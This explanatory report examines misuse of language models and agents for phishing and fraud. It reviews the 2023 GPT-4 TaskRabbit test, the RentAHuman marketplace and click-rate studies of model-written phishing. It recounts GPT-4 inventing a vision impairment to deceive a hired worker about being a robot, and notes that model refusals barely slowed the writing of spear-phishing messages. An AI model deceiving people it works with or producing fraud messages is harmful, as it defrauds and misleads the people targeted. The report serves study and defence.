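# Misuse of tool-using language models for cyberattacks and fraud that work by persuading people

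## What does it mean to attack through people with a language model?

Many cyberattacks, and nearly all frauds, depend on a person doing something for the attacker, such as an employee typing a password into a false login page or a pensioner transferring savings to a stranger. Security specialists use the term social engineering for deceiving or pressuring people into actions that harm them or their organisation. The practice is much older than AI. In 2014, hackers affiliated with the North Korean government reached sensitive data at Sony by sending deceptive emails to its executives, causing an estimated $70 million to $100 million in damage. Hazell (2023) recounts the case in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* and gives the usual explanation for the method's success, that people are often the most vulnerable part of a security system.

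A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Current models write fluent, personal messages and can carry on a conversation. When connected to other software, they can also browse the web, run programs and send email. An attacker who uses a language model to attack through people has it do some of this work, but still relies on a deceived person to hand over money or a password, or to take some other step the attack needs.

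### How a model acts

On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool-using model, or agent, is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example to book a flight to Oslo. The program that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold.

The model first proposes an action by producing a line of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a search for flights on 12 May. The scaffold then carries out the proposal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that scaffold code can put the model's output into the form that an outside service accepts, and may also check that a tool is safe to use. The airline's list of flights comes back as text, which *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) calls tool output. It joins the context, the text from which the model produces its next proposal.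 The loop repeats until the booking goes through or something fails.

According to *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), retrieving outside documents and using tools turned static language models into systems that act over long periods, beginning in the years after 2020.

The scaffold matters when interpreting evidence on misuse. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions, because an agent receives longer, more complicated inputs and differs in its outputs and interactions. A refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence that the same model would refuse inside a scaffold. A model that fails with a poor scaffold may also succeed with a better one.

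### Code, services and persuasion

Attackers can use a language model to write the code for a fraud or an intrusion, such as a fake website or a program that sorts stolen files. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that most malicious use of AI centred on producing text, code or media. Attackers used it to draft and translate deceptive messages, summarise stolen data and debug malicious software, while people kept control of aims, targets and deployment. Such reports, like those that AI companies publish about misuse of their own products, are first-hand, but the company chooses which cases to include.

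The scaffold lets the model operate services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines a service as an external system that an agent interacts with to do its task, such as a booking website where the agent buys a plane ticket for its user. An agent can use the same ability to open an account, place an advertisement or write to a stranger. For misuse, this mostly saves labour, because nobody has to copy each message from the chat window into a mailbox and each answer back again. In March, Microsoft had seen attackers experiment with agents but had not seen large-scale use, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk. Agents have improved a good deal in the nine months since.

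Attackers can use persuasion to reach targets that the other two abilities cannot. For example, a bank account may have no technical flaw worth exploiting, but its owner can empty it in a minute if persuaded to. A language model can also answer doubts that a fixed message leaves unanswered, and it can talk with many people at once.

None of the three abilities is suspicious in itself. A good customer-service agent needs all of them, so developers cannot simply remove them.

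### The main forms of deception

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of *social engineering*. Some cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The broader definition used here also includes gaining unauthorised access and committing fraud by winning a person's confidence. For example, a caller might claim to be from the IT department and get an employee to read out a login code.

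Phishing is social engineering that uses deceptive messages to get people to click, log in, pay or disclose something. The definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry mostly concern stealing information, often by posing as a legitimate business. One example of phishing is an identical notice sent to fifty thousand people that claims to come from a parcel company and asks for a small customs fee on a fake payment page.

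Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. For example, an accountant might receive an invoice that appears to come from a supplier her firm uses and that mentions a project she is working on. The attacker must first find out these details, which until recently took a lot of work.

Voice phishing is phishing by phone. For example, a finance clerk might get a call from someone who sounds like the director and asks for an urgent transfer. Microsoft says it has seen attackers use cloned voices of executives.

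In romance baiting, the fraudster builds an emotional relationship over days or weeks before asking for money, often as an investment. For example, a widower might chat every evening with a woman from a dating site. After six weeks, she mentions a trading platform that she says has made her money. He deposits money there and loses it. The woman is a persona, an invented identity that a scammer or a model uses to talk to people. Personas are also used outside romance scams. Microsoft describes North Korean workers who use AI to fabricate identities, get hired for remote jobs under them, and then answer their colleagues' messages.

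### Victim, helper, operator

A person can stand in three quite different places in such a scheme.

The person deceived pays the attacker or gives them access, but someone else may bear the loss. For example, when an employee gives away a password, the loss usually falls on the employer.

A helper does part of the attacker's work without knowing what it is for. For example, someone takes a small paid job online to photograph a building, receive a parcel or complete a website's check that its visitor is human. The task may be harmless in itself and paid as promised, so the helper has little reason to ask questions and may never learn that anything was wrong. Warnings about protecting one's savings do not cover this situation.

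The operator is the person who directs the model. An operator may be an experienced criminal who wants to save on wages or a beginner who could not have written the code. They may approve every message, or they may set a goal and check in once a day. An agent that runs unattended still has an operator, because someone started it and someone receives the money.

A conversation with a model can involve someone being robbed, someone the attacker is using, or the attacker. A safeguard that suits one of them may do nothing about the others.

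### Misuse and unasked deception

In misuse, a human operator intends the deception and uses the model to carry it out. A model can also make deceptive statements that nobody requested, while pursuing a goal that did not require them. In a 2023 test, for example, GPT-4 gave a hired worker a false reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to confirm that a website visitor is human. This report is mainly about misuse. It covers unrequested deception where it bears on misuse, chiefly because an operator who doesn't have to spell out the lie can avoid writing a request that looks like fraud.

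The remedies also differ. A developer can counter misuse by refusing requests and by monitoring and closing accounts. These measures do little when the operator is honest and the fault lies in how the model pursues a task. In that case, the developer has to change the model's behaviour or limit what the scaffold permits.

Misuse poses its own difficulty because the crime lies in what the operator intends to do with the text, and the text often doesn't show that intent. Hazell points out that a request for an email to be used in spear phishing looks to a model much like a request for one to be used in marketing.

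### Clicks, compliance and uplift

Experimenters cannot ethically rob people to see whether a method works, so they measure something short of the loss.

The click-through rate is the share of recipients who press the link in a test message. It is easy to count, but it can overstate the harm an attack would do. In an invented example, 1,000 people receive a message and 100 click, a rate of 10%. Twenty of those who click enter a password. An additional login check stops the attacker on fifteen of those accounts, and the bank blocks the payment on three of the remaining five, so two people lose money. A message that doubled the clicks would double the losses only if the new clickers behaved like the original ones after clicking and the later defences worked equally well. The link in a test is harmless, so the experiment normally ends before the steps that would cause harm. The rate can also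 understate harm, because romance baiting may never involve a link.

The compliance rate is the share of people who do what they are asked to do in a conversation. It comes closer to measuring what matters, but it depends heavily on the request. Getting half of all participants to install a harmless app is weak evidence of how many would hand over their savings. Two compliance rates are comparable only if the requests were similar and people stood to lose similar amounts by agreeing.

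Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth. Measuring it requires a comparison, which many alarming figures lack. Each dimension needs to be measured separately, because AI can improve one without improving the others. In a small experiment that Hazell describes, SNAP_R, an early program that wrote phishing posts for Twitter, produced posts six times faster than a human did, with a similar click rate. That is roughly no uplift in persuasiveness but a sixfold uplift in speed, which could still be worth having for a criminal who pays by the hour.

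### The concern takes shape in 2023

In 2018, before the current models existed, Miles Brundage and colleagues warned in a report on the malicious use of AI that attackers would be able to tailor messages to each target on a scale no human staff could match. At the time, building such a system took considerable skill and brought modest gains. In 2023, two documents examined this threat with models that the public could use.

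The first, in March, was OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the new model's risks and how it was tested. Outside experts tried the model on the tasks involved in social engineering and judged it "not a ready-made upgrade" to existing methods, because it struggled with factual work such as listing targets and bringing in recent information. However, it drafted realistic messages when given enough background about a target. Testers from the Alignment Research Center also tried the model on tasks that included phishing a particular individual and hiring people online. They found early versions ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources without human help.

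Hazell's paper, which followed in May, divides a spear phishing campaign into three stages: collecting information on the target, contacting the target, and compromising the target's system. Hazell used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual messages for more than 600 British Members of Parliament from public biographical text. A message cost less than a cent with the cheaper model and a few cents with the better one. Hazell estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write a thousand messages for $10 in under two hours. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity, needed only a few hours for the key steps, and was little hindered by the models' trained refusals.

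The economic argument is the most durable part of the paper. A tailored attack pays only if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the target is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of preparing the attack. When *c* includes hours of research, only the rich and powerful are worth attacking. When it falls to cents, ordinary people become worth attacking individually. But this holds only to the extent that writing and research make up the cost. An attacker must still deliver the messages, keep false sites running and move the stolen money, and cheaper text doesn't reduce those costs.

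The experiment is weak evidence that such attacks succeed. The paper does not report sending any messages to MPs, so it has no click-through rate. Hazell judged the messages realistic but concedes that parts of them read as exaggerated or contrived. The paper also cites the security firm Darktrace, which saw novel social engineering attacks on its customers rise by 135% between January and February 2023. Darktrace attributed the rise to chatbots, but a rise over two months cannot establish that they caused it.

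Hazell doubted that developers could remove the danger through training without making models much less useful, and proposed controlling access instead. If people can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can screen requests with a second model, now called a misuse classifier, as well as trace abuse and ban users. Under verified access, which is stricter, the developer opens sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Hazell recognized that open-weight models undermine both measures, because anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's supervision. The same paper tested one such model. Its best messages were nearly as good as GPT-3.5's, but others were irrelevant to the target.

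Hazell also expected later agents to talk with their targets and win their trust before attacking. Auto-GPT, an experimental scaffold from that spring, already chained a model's outputs together to pursue open-ended goals.

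## Can a model get people to do things for it without their knowing why?

The best-known evidence is the 2023 test in which GPT-4 gave a hired worker a false reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA. Most retellings are based on five lines in OpenAI's system card. The Alignment Research Center, the outside group that ran the test, also published *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page chronological record of the agent's actions that leaves a rather different impression.

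### The TaskRabbit test, step by step

The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4, placed in a scaffold, could gather resources and copy itself without human help. For this run, they gave it a narrower task involving 2Captcha, a website that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. Opening an account there required solving a CAPTCHA, and the model under test could not process images. The researchers therefore instructed it to use TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small tasks, to find a human who would open the account and send back the login details. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it.

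The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out each click and keystroke it specified and typed back what the page showed. The Center reported that the researcher was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.

The model wrote the task description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered the worker's question about which email address to use. Sixteen minutes after the two exchanged greetings, the worker reported that the account was ready. The model tried to log in to check and ran into another CAPTCHA. In its next line of reasoning, it proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted that line and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then went back to the worker.

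The worker solved one CAPTCHA from a screenshot, and the site showed another. The worker then asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it told the worker it had a vision impairment. A human had written the step that led back to the worker, but the model wrote the lie itself, and the published record contains no instruction to lie.

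The worker solved the second CAPTCHA too, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before entering the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher stopped there because they didn't want to press the worker any further, so the model never got into the account it had paid for.

### What the short version left out

In OpenAI's summary, the model messages a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved, the worker asks the question, the model reasons and replies, and the worker provides the results. Each line is accurate, but a reader would conclude that the trick worked, and the summary omits that people chose the plan, paid for it, operated the browser and wrote one of the steps. OpenAI did warn that the examples in the system card were cherry-picked, but the story has been repeated without that warning. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* entry lists the worker as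 a party harmed when GPT-4 reportedly posed as a blind person, and does not mention the failed login.

As evidence of autonomy the test is weak. The model got stuck once on a matter of planning, and a human got it out. The Alignment Research Center explains that it then allowed help with obstacles that seemed trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond what current models could do. It dropped this kind of help in its later evaluations. The aim was reasonable, but a run with such help cannot show that the model would have got there alone. (It cannot show much about the agents of 2026 either, which do not need a person to press the buttons.)

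The evidence on deception is stronger. When an honest answer would have put the task at risk, GPT-4 gave a specific and plausible false explanation, and its written reasoning makes this hard to explain as confusion. However, the researchers had already given the model a false name to use, so it was in a sense continuing a deception they had started. This is also one selected run, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have lied.

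The blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* goes further, arguing that the model had completed its assigned task before the researcher intervened and that a fair researcher would have stopped there. The first claim is nearly right, although the only evidence that the account worked was the worker's word, which the model was trying to check. The complaint is a reason not to read the test as a display of autonomy, but it doesn't weaken the finding about deception, because nobody at the Center wrote the excuse.

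The lie also came only after the worker had opened an account for a stranger and solved one CAPTCHA, having been paid $20 and given an ordinary-sounding description of the task. The researchers made no comparison run, so nobody knows whether the worker would have stopped helping after an honest answer. But the sequence suggests that an operator may need very little persuasion to recruit an unwitting helper, as long as the task looks harmless and pays.

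### Agents as employers

In February 2026 a software engineer, Alexander Liteplo, launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can search for people, book them and pay them to do tasks in the physical world. Agents can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. Any program with an API key, a kind of password for software, can also use the site, and people can post tasks through the web page.

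For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through what they call programmatic channels, 47 through MCP and 52 through API keys. The other 204 came through the web page.

People, rather than autonomous agents, may have decided to offer some or all of the 99 jobs, because the channel shows only how a listing reached the site. For example, someone can use an API key and a short script to post a spreadsheet of jobs without involving a language model. A listing also arrives through MCP when a person dictates it to a chatbot, reads it over and tells the chatbot to post it.

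Mehta and Deshkumar recognise the problem and looked for further signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Across the programmatic channels, 41.8% of consecutive listings appeared less than a minute apart, against 16.7% on the web page. They also found near-identical titles, and web addresses where workers were to send their results, apparently for a program to collect. This is decent evidence that software did the posting. A mail-merge program would leave similar traces, though, so they don't show whether a model chose to hire somebody or a person wrote a script to do it. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound, since a bot can also operate the web page. It is a lower bound for automated posting, but the data don't establish one for autonomous agents.

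Workers had even less information to judge from. The requester-type field was "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones.

### How much of it was abuse?

Both researchers separately marked whether each listing was relevant to security. They then sorted the relevant ones into six classes: referral fraud, credential fraud, social media manipulation, identity impersonation, automated reconnaissance and bypassing login checks.

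For the first step they report an agreement of 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. They also report that they disagreed on 24 listings, and the two figures do not fit together. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. With 24 disagreements, *p*ₒ is 279/303, or 0.92. If each coder marked about 17% of listings as relevant, *p*ₑ is 0.17² + 0.83², or about 0.72, and kappa also comes out at about 0.72. Even if each had marked half the listings, the split most favourable to a high score, kappa would reach only 0.84. Agreement of 0.72 is still respectable for judgements of this kind, so the coding isn't worthless, but the published figure is too high or the count of disagreements is wrong.

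The number of abusive listings is uncertain too. The six classes add up to 35, but the total in the later test of screening rules is 51, so 12% or 17% of the listings were abusive, depending on which count is right. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from the early 2010s that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional site for hiring people. The definitions may differ, so the lower share on RentAHuman is not reassuring in itself. The older research does show that people were hiring strangers online for shady piecework long before agents were.

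The study's median price of $25 per worker covers all listings except two joke offers of around a million dollars. People have come to treat it as the price of the abuse, partly because the study's abstract presents it that way. Most of the abuse cost less, with median prices of $13 or less in four of the six classes.

### Did anyone do the work?

Posting a job does not guarantee that anyone will do it. Mehta and Deshkumar's own numbers contradict their statement that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, had found some or all of the workers they wanted.

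A single listing can offer many places, such as 500 for a small action on social media, and the 303 listings together offered 12,049. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute 194 of the 295 to just nine listings, which makes sense only if 295 is a count of places. The correct rate is therefore 295 / 12,049, or 2.4%. The status of the listings also supports this, since 168 were still open and 50 were cancelled, leaving 85 marked as assigned, completed or partly filled. A separate breakdown by channel gives a fill rate of only 0.8%, so even 2.4% may be too high.

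A filled place also does not mean that the job was finished. Of the 37 listings marked completed, 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters get applicants to do the work and then close the listing without paying. One of the two researchers applied for a low-risk job, following an Instagram page, and did it but was never accepted or paid. This is only one case, and the record would look the same if a requester had lost interest and closed the listing.

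Eva Wolfangel investigated the platform for the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (Artificial Studio, 2026) summarises her investigation in a post that also advertises the company's own AI tools. According to this second-hand account, one of her sources, the business informatics researcher Christopher Helm, found the site's internal data open to anyone and downloaded it in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. None of the hundreds of users Helm contacted had ever received a job, though some had paid $10 a month for a badge that promised more attention from agents. Wolfangel also spoke to three people who had publicly said that a bot hired them through the site. All three admitted that they had approached the bot themselves and dealt with it on X.

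Other counts also support the doubts about the site's size, though less strongly. Two days after the launch, the site claimed 73,000 people for hire, while Futurism could see 83 profiles. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that a security lapse in March exposed 187,714 users' email addresses. This suggests that the site had many sign-ups, but far fewer than the 539,000 workers it had claimed by late February.

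The study and the investigation disagree most directly about whether anyone was hired. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 295 filled places, and Helm found no bookings. Both could be right, because a requester on the site can either book a particular person or post a task that many people apply for, and Helm's zeros may cover only direct bookings. The places may also have been recorded as filled with no work or payment afterwards. Neither source documents an agent on RentAHuman hiring a person who then did the job and got paid.

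A reporter also failed to earn anything there. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of *WIRED* offered himself for two days at $5 an hour. No agent approached him, so he applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. His last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, also turned out to be an advertisement for AI, according to Wilkins's article on the test. Because the real purpose of both tasks was publicity, Rogers called the whole site part of the AI hype machine.

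RentAHuman is thus poor evidence that agents are already directing people at scale, but people do seem willing to take the work. The study gives two totals for applications to the 303 listings: 50,953 in one passage and 29,953 in its breakdown by channel. One listing that the coders classed as credential fraud drew 87 applications. Some applicants may have been fake, but the site visibly lacked employers who paid. An operator with money can hire real workers on an established site, as the researchers did in 2023.

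### Screening the listings

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules based on word patterns and numerical thresholds and applied them to all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), and the coders had judged all but one of these abusive.

This result is close to what anyone would get by writing rules for examples already sorted. The researchers had read every listing and knew which ones the rules should catch. They argue that fixing the labels first prevented circularity. That kept the original labels independent of the rules, but the researchers could still write the rules to fit the labels. The rules also influenced the final labels, because they caught two borderline listings that the coders then re-examined and added to the abusive ones. The coders also left obvious tests and spam out of the false positives.

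A fair trial would keep the rules fixed and run them on listings posted later, preferably on another site. It would probably produce more than the single false positive found here, because one rule, which looks for many places at low pay, flagged 35 of the 52 listings, and plenty of honest bulk work fits that description. Mehta and Deshkumar call the set a minimum baseline and accept that a sophisticated poster could get round it. They do show that in February 2026 much of the abuse was open enough for even crude filters to catch, and that the site was apparently not using any.

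A filter of this sort is least useful for the person who doesn't know why the job exists, because it checks one listing at a time and that listing may contain nothing wrong. An Iranian lawyer who joined the site out of curiosity explains in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) that an agent could split one harmful goal into errands for different strangers, each harmless by itself, so that no worker sees the whole. The lawyer considers this scenario realistic but cites no case of it. To detect it, a platform would have to look at everything one requester has asked for, across workers and over time.

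Some of Mehta and Deshkumar's other proposals address the problem more directly. They want platforms to label requesters truthfully, show workers which channel a listing came through and warn them about risky categories. They would also require a human to approve listings that exceed a certain price or number of places. A worker who learns that the requester is an unattended program still doesn't know the task's purpose, but has a reason to ask about it.

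### Who is responsible?

Criminals can find unwitting helpers without language models. *Job-Scamming* (Wannenmacher, 2026), a warning published by the fact-checking site Mimikama, describes false job advertisements that lead applicants through a supposed identity check. By completing it, applicants open a bank account in their own name for the fraudsters. *Betrug auf dem Arbeitsmarkt*, in the Stuttgarter Zeitung, notes that victims of such schemes can unintentionally become offenders. The legal question about hired helpers is therefore an old one, and language models change only who, or what, gives the instructions.

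*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) analyzes this situation mainly under UK law. It starts from the principle of the innocent agent, using "agent" in the older sense of a person who acts for someone else. If one person gets another to commit a criminal act, and the second doesn't know what is going on, the law treats the first as the perpetrator. In *Saunders & Archer*, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of the child's murder but did not convict the wife.

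An operator who uses an AI agent to commit a crime is guilty, whether the agent does the work itself or hires people for parts of it. The hired person's liability depends on what they know. Someone who doesn't know they are helping with a crime is what the law calls an innocent agent, but Krook points out that a worker who suspects a crime and prefers not to ask may, through wilful ignorance, have the guilty mind the law requires. By that standard, a person who photographs a shopfront for $10 is in a much safer legal position than one who opens accounts in bulk for a stranger.

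The case is harder when an operator sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, hiring people along the way. The operator did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, the workers did not know about it, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and tries to measure it with five scenarios, each involving four parties. Of the twenty outcomes, one is clear liability, ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no liability. This tally overstates the gap because five of the nine are the agent, counted once per scenario, and other parties can still be liable when one is not.

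The lawyer writing for JURIST describes the same difficulty from the operator's side. Criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and an agent with a broad goal can issue an unlawful instruction that its operator never wrote or reviewed. The lawyer adds that the operator could not have predicted the instruction. That is true of the exact instruction, but someone who gives an agent a payment card, an open-ended goal and no supervision may well foresee that it could deceive the people it hires, and a court might call that reckless.

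The worker is worse off when nobody can identify the operator. Krook observes that the worker may then be the only identifiable person involved, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

Krook would close the gap by making users and hired workers strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. Krook would also create separate offences for knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards and make developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing agents themselves, because a sanction against one running copy achieves nothing if the user can open a new chat, and a sanction against the whole model affects every other use of it.

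The proposal for workers is the most doubtful of these. Strict liability makes sense for people who can find out about a risk and avoid it, and a hired stranger who sees only one errand would struggle to do either. The worker can't even tell whether there is a person to question if the site describes nearly every requester as human. Strict liability could also remove much of the innocent-agent principle's protection, depending on how broadly courts read "common knowledge".

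Krook also discusses tying each agent's actions to an identified human user. Payment already does this partly, because somebody has to fund the card. The lawyer found that RentAHuman settled through ordinary card and bank transfers, and only 13 of the 303 listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample quoted a price in cryptocurrency. But a payment leads investigators to the account holder, and in the job scams Wannenmacher describes, the holder is another person who didn't know what the account was for.

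## How well do phishing messages written by models work?

Since 2023, several research groups have tested how often people fall for phishing messages written by language models, mostly by sending them harmless imitations and counting the clicks. Click-through rates ranged from under 4% to as much as 81%. These differences come at least as much from how each group designed its test as from which model it used.

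### The first comparisons with human writers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people for *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) through flyers and mailing lists at a university. Each volunteer got a $5 gift card and answered questions about their hobbies, the brands they bought and the newsletters they read. The researchers told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would count clicks. An ethics board allowed this deception, and the researchers explained it to the volunteers afterwards.

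Heiding and colleagues randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of 28 and reported each group's click rate as a range. Everyone received an offer connected with Starbucks, a brand many of them had named. The control group got an existing phishing email, and 19 to 28% clicked. GPT-4 wrote the second group's message, and 30 to 44% clicked. People wrote the third group's message using the V-Triad, a set of psychological rules by Arun Vishwanath, one of the researchers, for making a message credible, relevant and consistent with what the recipient expects to see. In that group, 69 to 79% clicked. The fourth group's message was written using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad, and 43 to 81% clicked.

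The human writers clearly did better than GPT-4 alone, since the bottom of their range is 25 points above the top of GPT-4's. It is much less certain that GPT-4 beat the ordinary phishing email. Its lead was between 2 and 25 points, and with only 28 people per group, a lead of that size could be due to chance.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), first released as a preprint, reports a second experiment, run in 2024 by a partly different team. The 101 participants were recruited in much the same way and again told to expect marketing. This time the control group received a reworked piece of spam from the researchers' own inboxes, and 12% clicked. The second group received a single message about a research collaboration, which human experts had made broad enough to interest everyone in a group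 of students and researchers, and 54% clicked. For the third group, a tool-using model looked up each person on the web, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual message, and the software sent it without human involvement. In this group, 54% also clicked. For the fourth group, people checked the model's work and could correct it, and 56% clicked.

Heiding and colleagues saw a large improvement over 2023, when models still needed human help to match experts. The models had improved, but their task had also changed. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote one message for everybody, and in 2024 Claude wrote a separate one for each person. The human experts' rate fell from at least 69% to 54%, though the experts had presumably not got worse. If a change of message and volunteers can shift the human rate by 15 points or more, it could also account for a good part of the model's gain.

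### What 54% means with 26 people

According to the preprint's abstract, the automated messages performed "350% better than the control group". The sum behind this is

(54 − 12) / 12 = 3.5.

The automated messages therefore drew four and a half times as many clicks as the control, a difference of 42 percentage points.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the click rates to one decimal place, which is precise enough to work out how many people clicked. In the control group, 3 of 26 people clicked, compared with 13 of 24 for the human experts, 14 of 26 for full automation and 14 of 25 for automation with human help. (Another passage in the article swaps the last two group sizes, but the rate for full automation was 53.8%, which is impossible with 25 people.) The apparent two-point improvement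 from human help arises because that group had one fewer person, with the same 14 clicks.

The 350% improvement is relative to a control group in which only three people clicked. It would have been 250% if four had clicked, and 600% if two had.

The usual formula for the margin of error around a rate is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of people and 1.96 sets the conventional 95% level of confidence. For *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 26 it comes to 0.19, so the 54% carries roughly 20 points either way and the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. For the control group, a method better suited to small counts gives a range of about 4% to 29%. The two ranges do not overlap, so it is safe to say that the automated messages beat this particular control.

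The claim that they performed on par with human experts has far weaker support. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 28 percentage points, so the model could be much better or much worse than the experts. The researchers would have needed around 770 people in each group to reduce that margin to 5 points.

A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert messages. Oddly, those messages did better, with 8 of the 11 recipients clicking (72%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the message as intended (38%). With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, but the experts may have matched the model only because of the error.

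### University staff and older volunteers

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,129 employees at a large American university. The researchers worked with the university's security team, which already ran regular phishing exercises. The messages went out as one of these exercises rather than to volunteers, and the researchers received only anonymised data.

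In lateral phishing, an attacker takes over one account inside an organisation and uses it to write to the owner's colleagues. The test imitated three such situations: a request from the recipient's supervisor, a notice about an upcoming campus event and a job offer from an unknown colleague. GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote messages for each situation from identical instructions. The researchers lightly edited the human drafts so that both versions matched in sender, subject, urgency and amount of personal detail.

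Overall, GPT-4's messages were as effective as the professional's. The two did about equally well in the supervisor's role, and GPT-4 did significantly better with the campus event. This study is much firmer evidence of parity than the other 2024 experiment, with its 24 and 26 people, because it was larger. But the parity is narrow, because the editing removed most of what a skilled fraudster could do better than a model, such as choosing a cleverer pretext, and the only human writer knew about communications rather than fraud.

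For the 2025 test with older people, Heiding and Lermen worked with the news agency Reuters and recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers agreed to take part in a study on emails, and each received one to three messages. Five chatbots wrote all the messages, so the test did not compare models with human writers. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page that explained the study. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 people, or 11%, clicked. It calls them "compromised", although they only opened a link.

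Counted by message, the click rate was 12 in 268, or 4.5%. Messages from Meta's chatbot drew 8 of the 12 clicks, and those from ChatGPT drew none. These results are not enough to rank the chatbots, because only 33 of the messages came from ChatGPT, and no clicks in 33 messages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Reuters also cautioned in *We set out to craft a phishing scam* that the test was meant to assess such messages in general.

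### What personalisation adds

Hazell's argument about cheap spear phishing assumed that tailored messages work better than generic ones. The 2024 experiment fits that assumption but cannot measure the effect of tailoring, because its tailored messages differed from the control in nearly every other way. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that effect among the 7,741 staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They presented the results in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a major academic conference.

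The researchers searched the web for each work email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote individual messages to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to another 100, spending seven minutes on each message. Everyone else received one of two general messages, either a password notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

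The study was part of the university's compulsory security training, so staff did not give individual consent and could not withdraw. The elected staff council had approved this. The university told all staff beforehand that test messages would arrive in the next few weeks and that they should not click on anything suspicious.

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the models' personalised messages and 3.9% for the general ones, so personalisation almost tripled the rate. The 10.0% should be 10.4% (330 clicks from 3,177 delivered messages), because it divides clicks by all messages sent, while the 3.9% divides them by messages delivered.

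A larger problem is that the two groups were not comparable. Most of the general messages went to staff about whom the web search had found nothing, and those staff may have had different jobs or checked their email less often. To account for this, the researchers also sent general messages to 600 randomly chosen people about whom public information was available. Of the 547 messages that arrived, 32 drew a click, a rate of 5.9%. Among people with public information, personalisation therefore raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%. This is a real effect, but the increase, a factor of 1.8 with a margin of error from about 1.25 to 2.5, is much smaller than the headline figure.

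More public information did not make the models' messages work better. Among the third of people with the least information, 12.7% clicked, compared with 12.1% in the middle third and 6.3% in the third with the most. The last figure is barely above the 5.5% that general messages got from the same kind of people. Czybik and colleagues think that the models, given a long profile, paraphrased it and strayed from it, so fewer concrete details survived. This may be part of the explanation, but the differences they measured are small. The typical message kept 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a short one. The models also wrote mostly about things like conferences and collaborations. Well-known academics get many unsolicited invitations and may have learned to ignore them.

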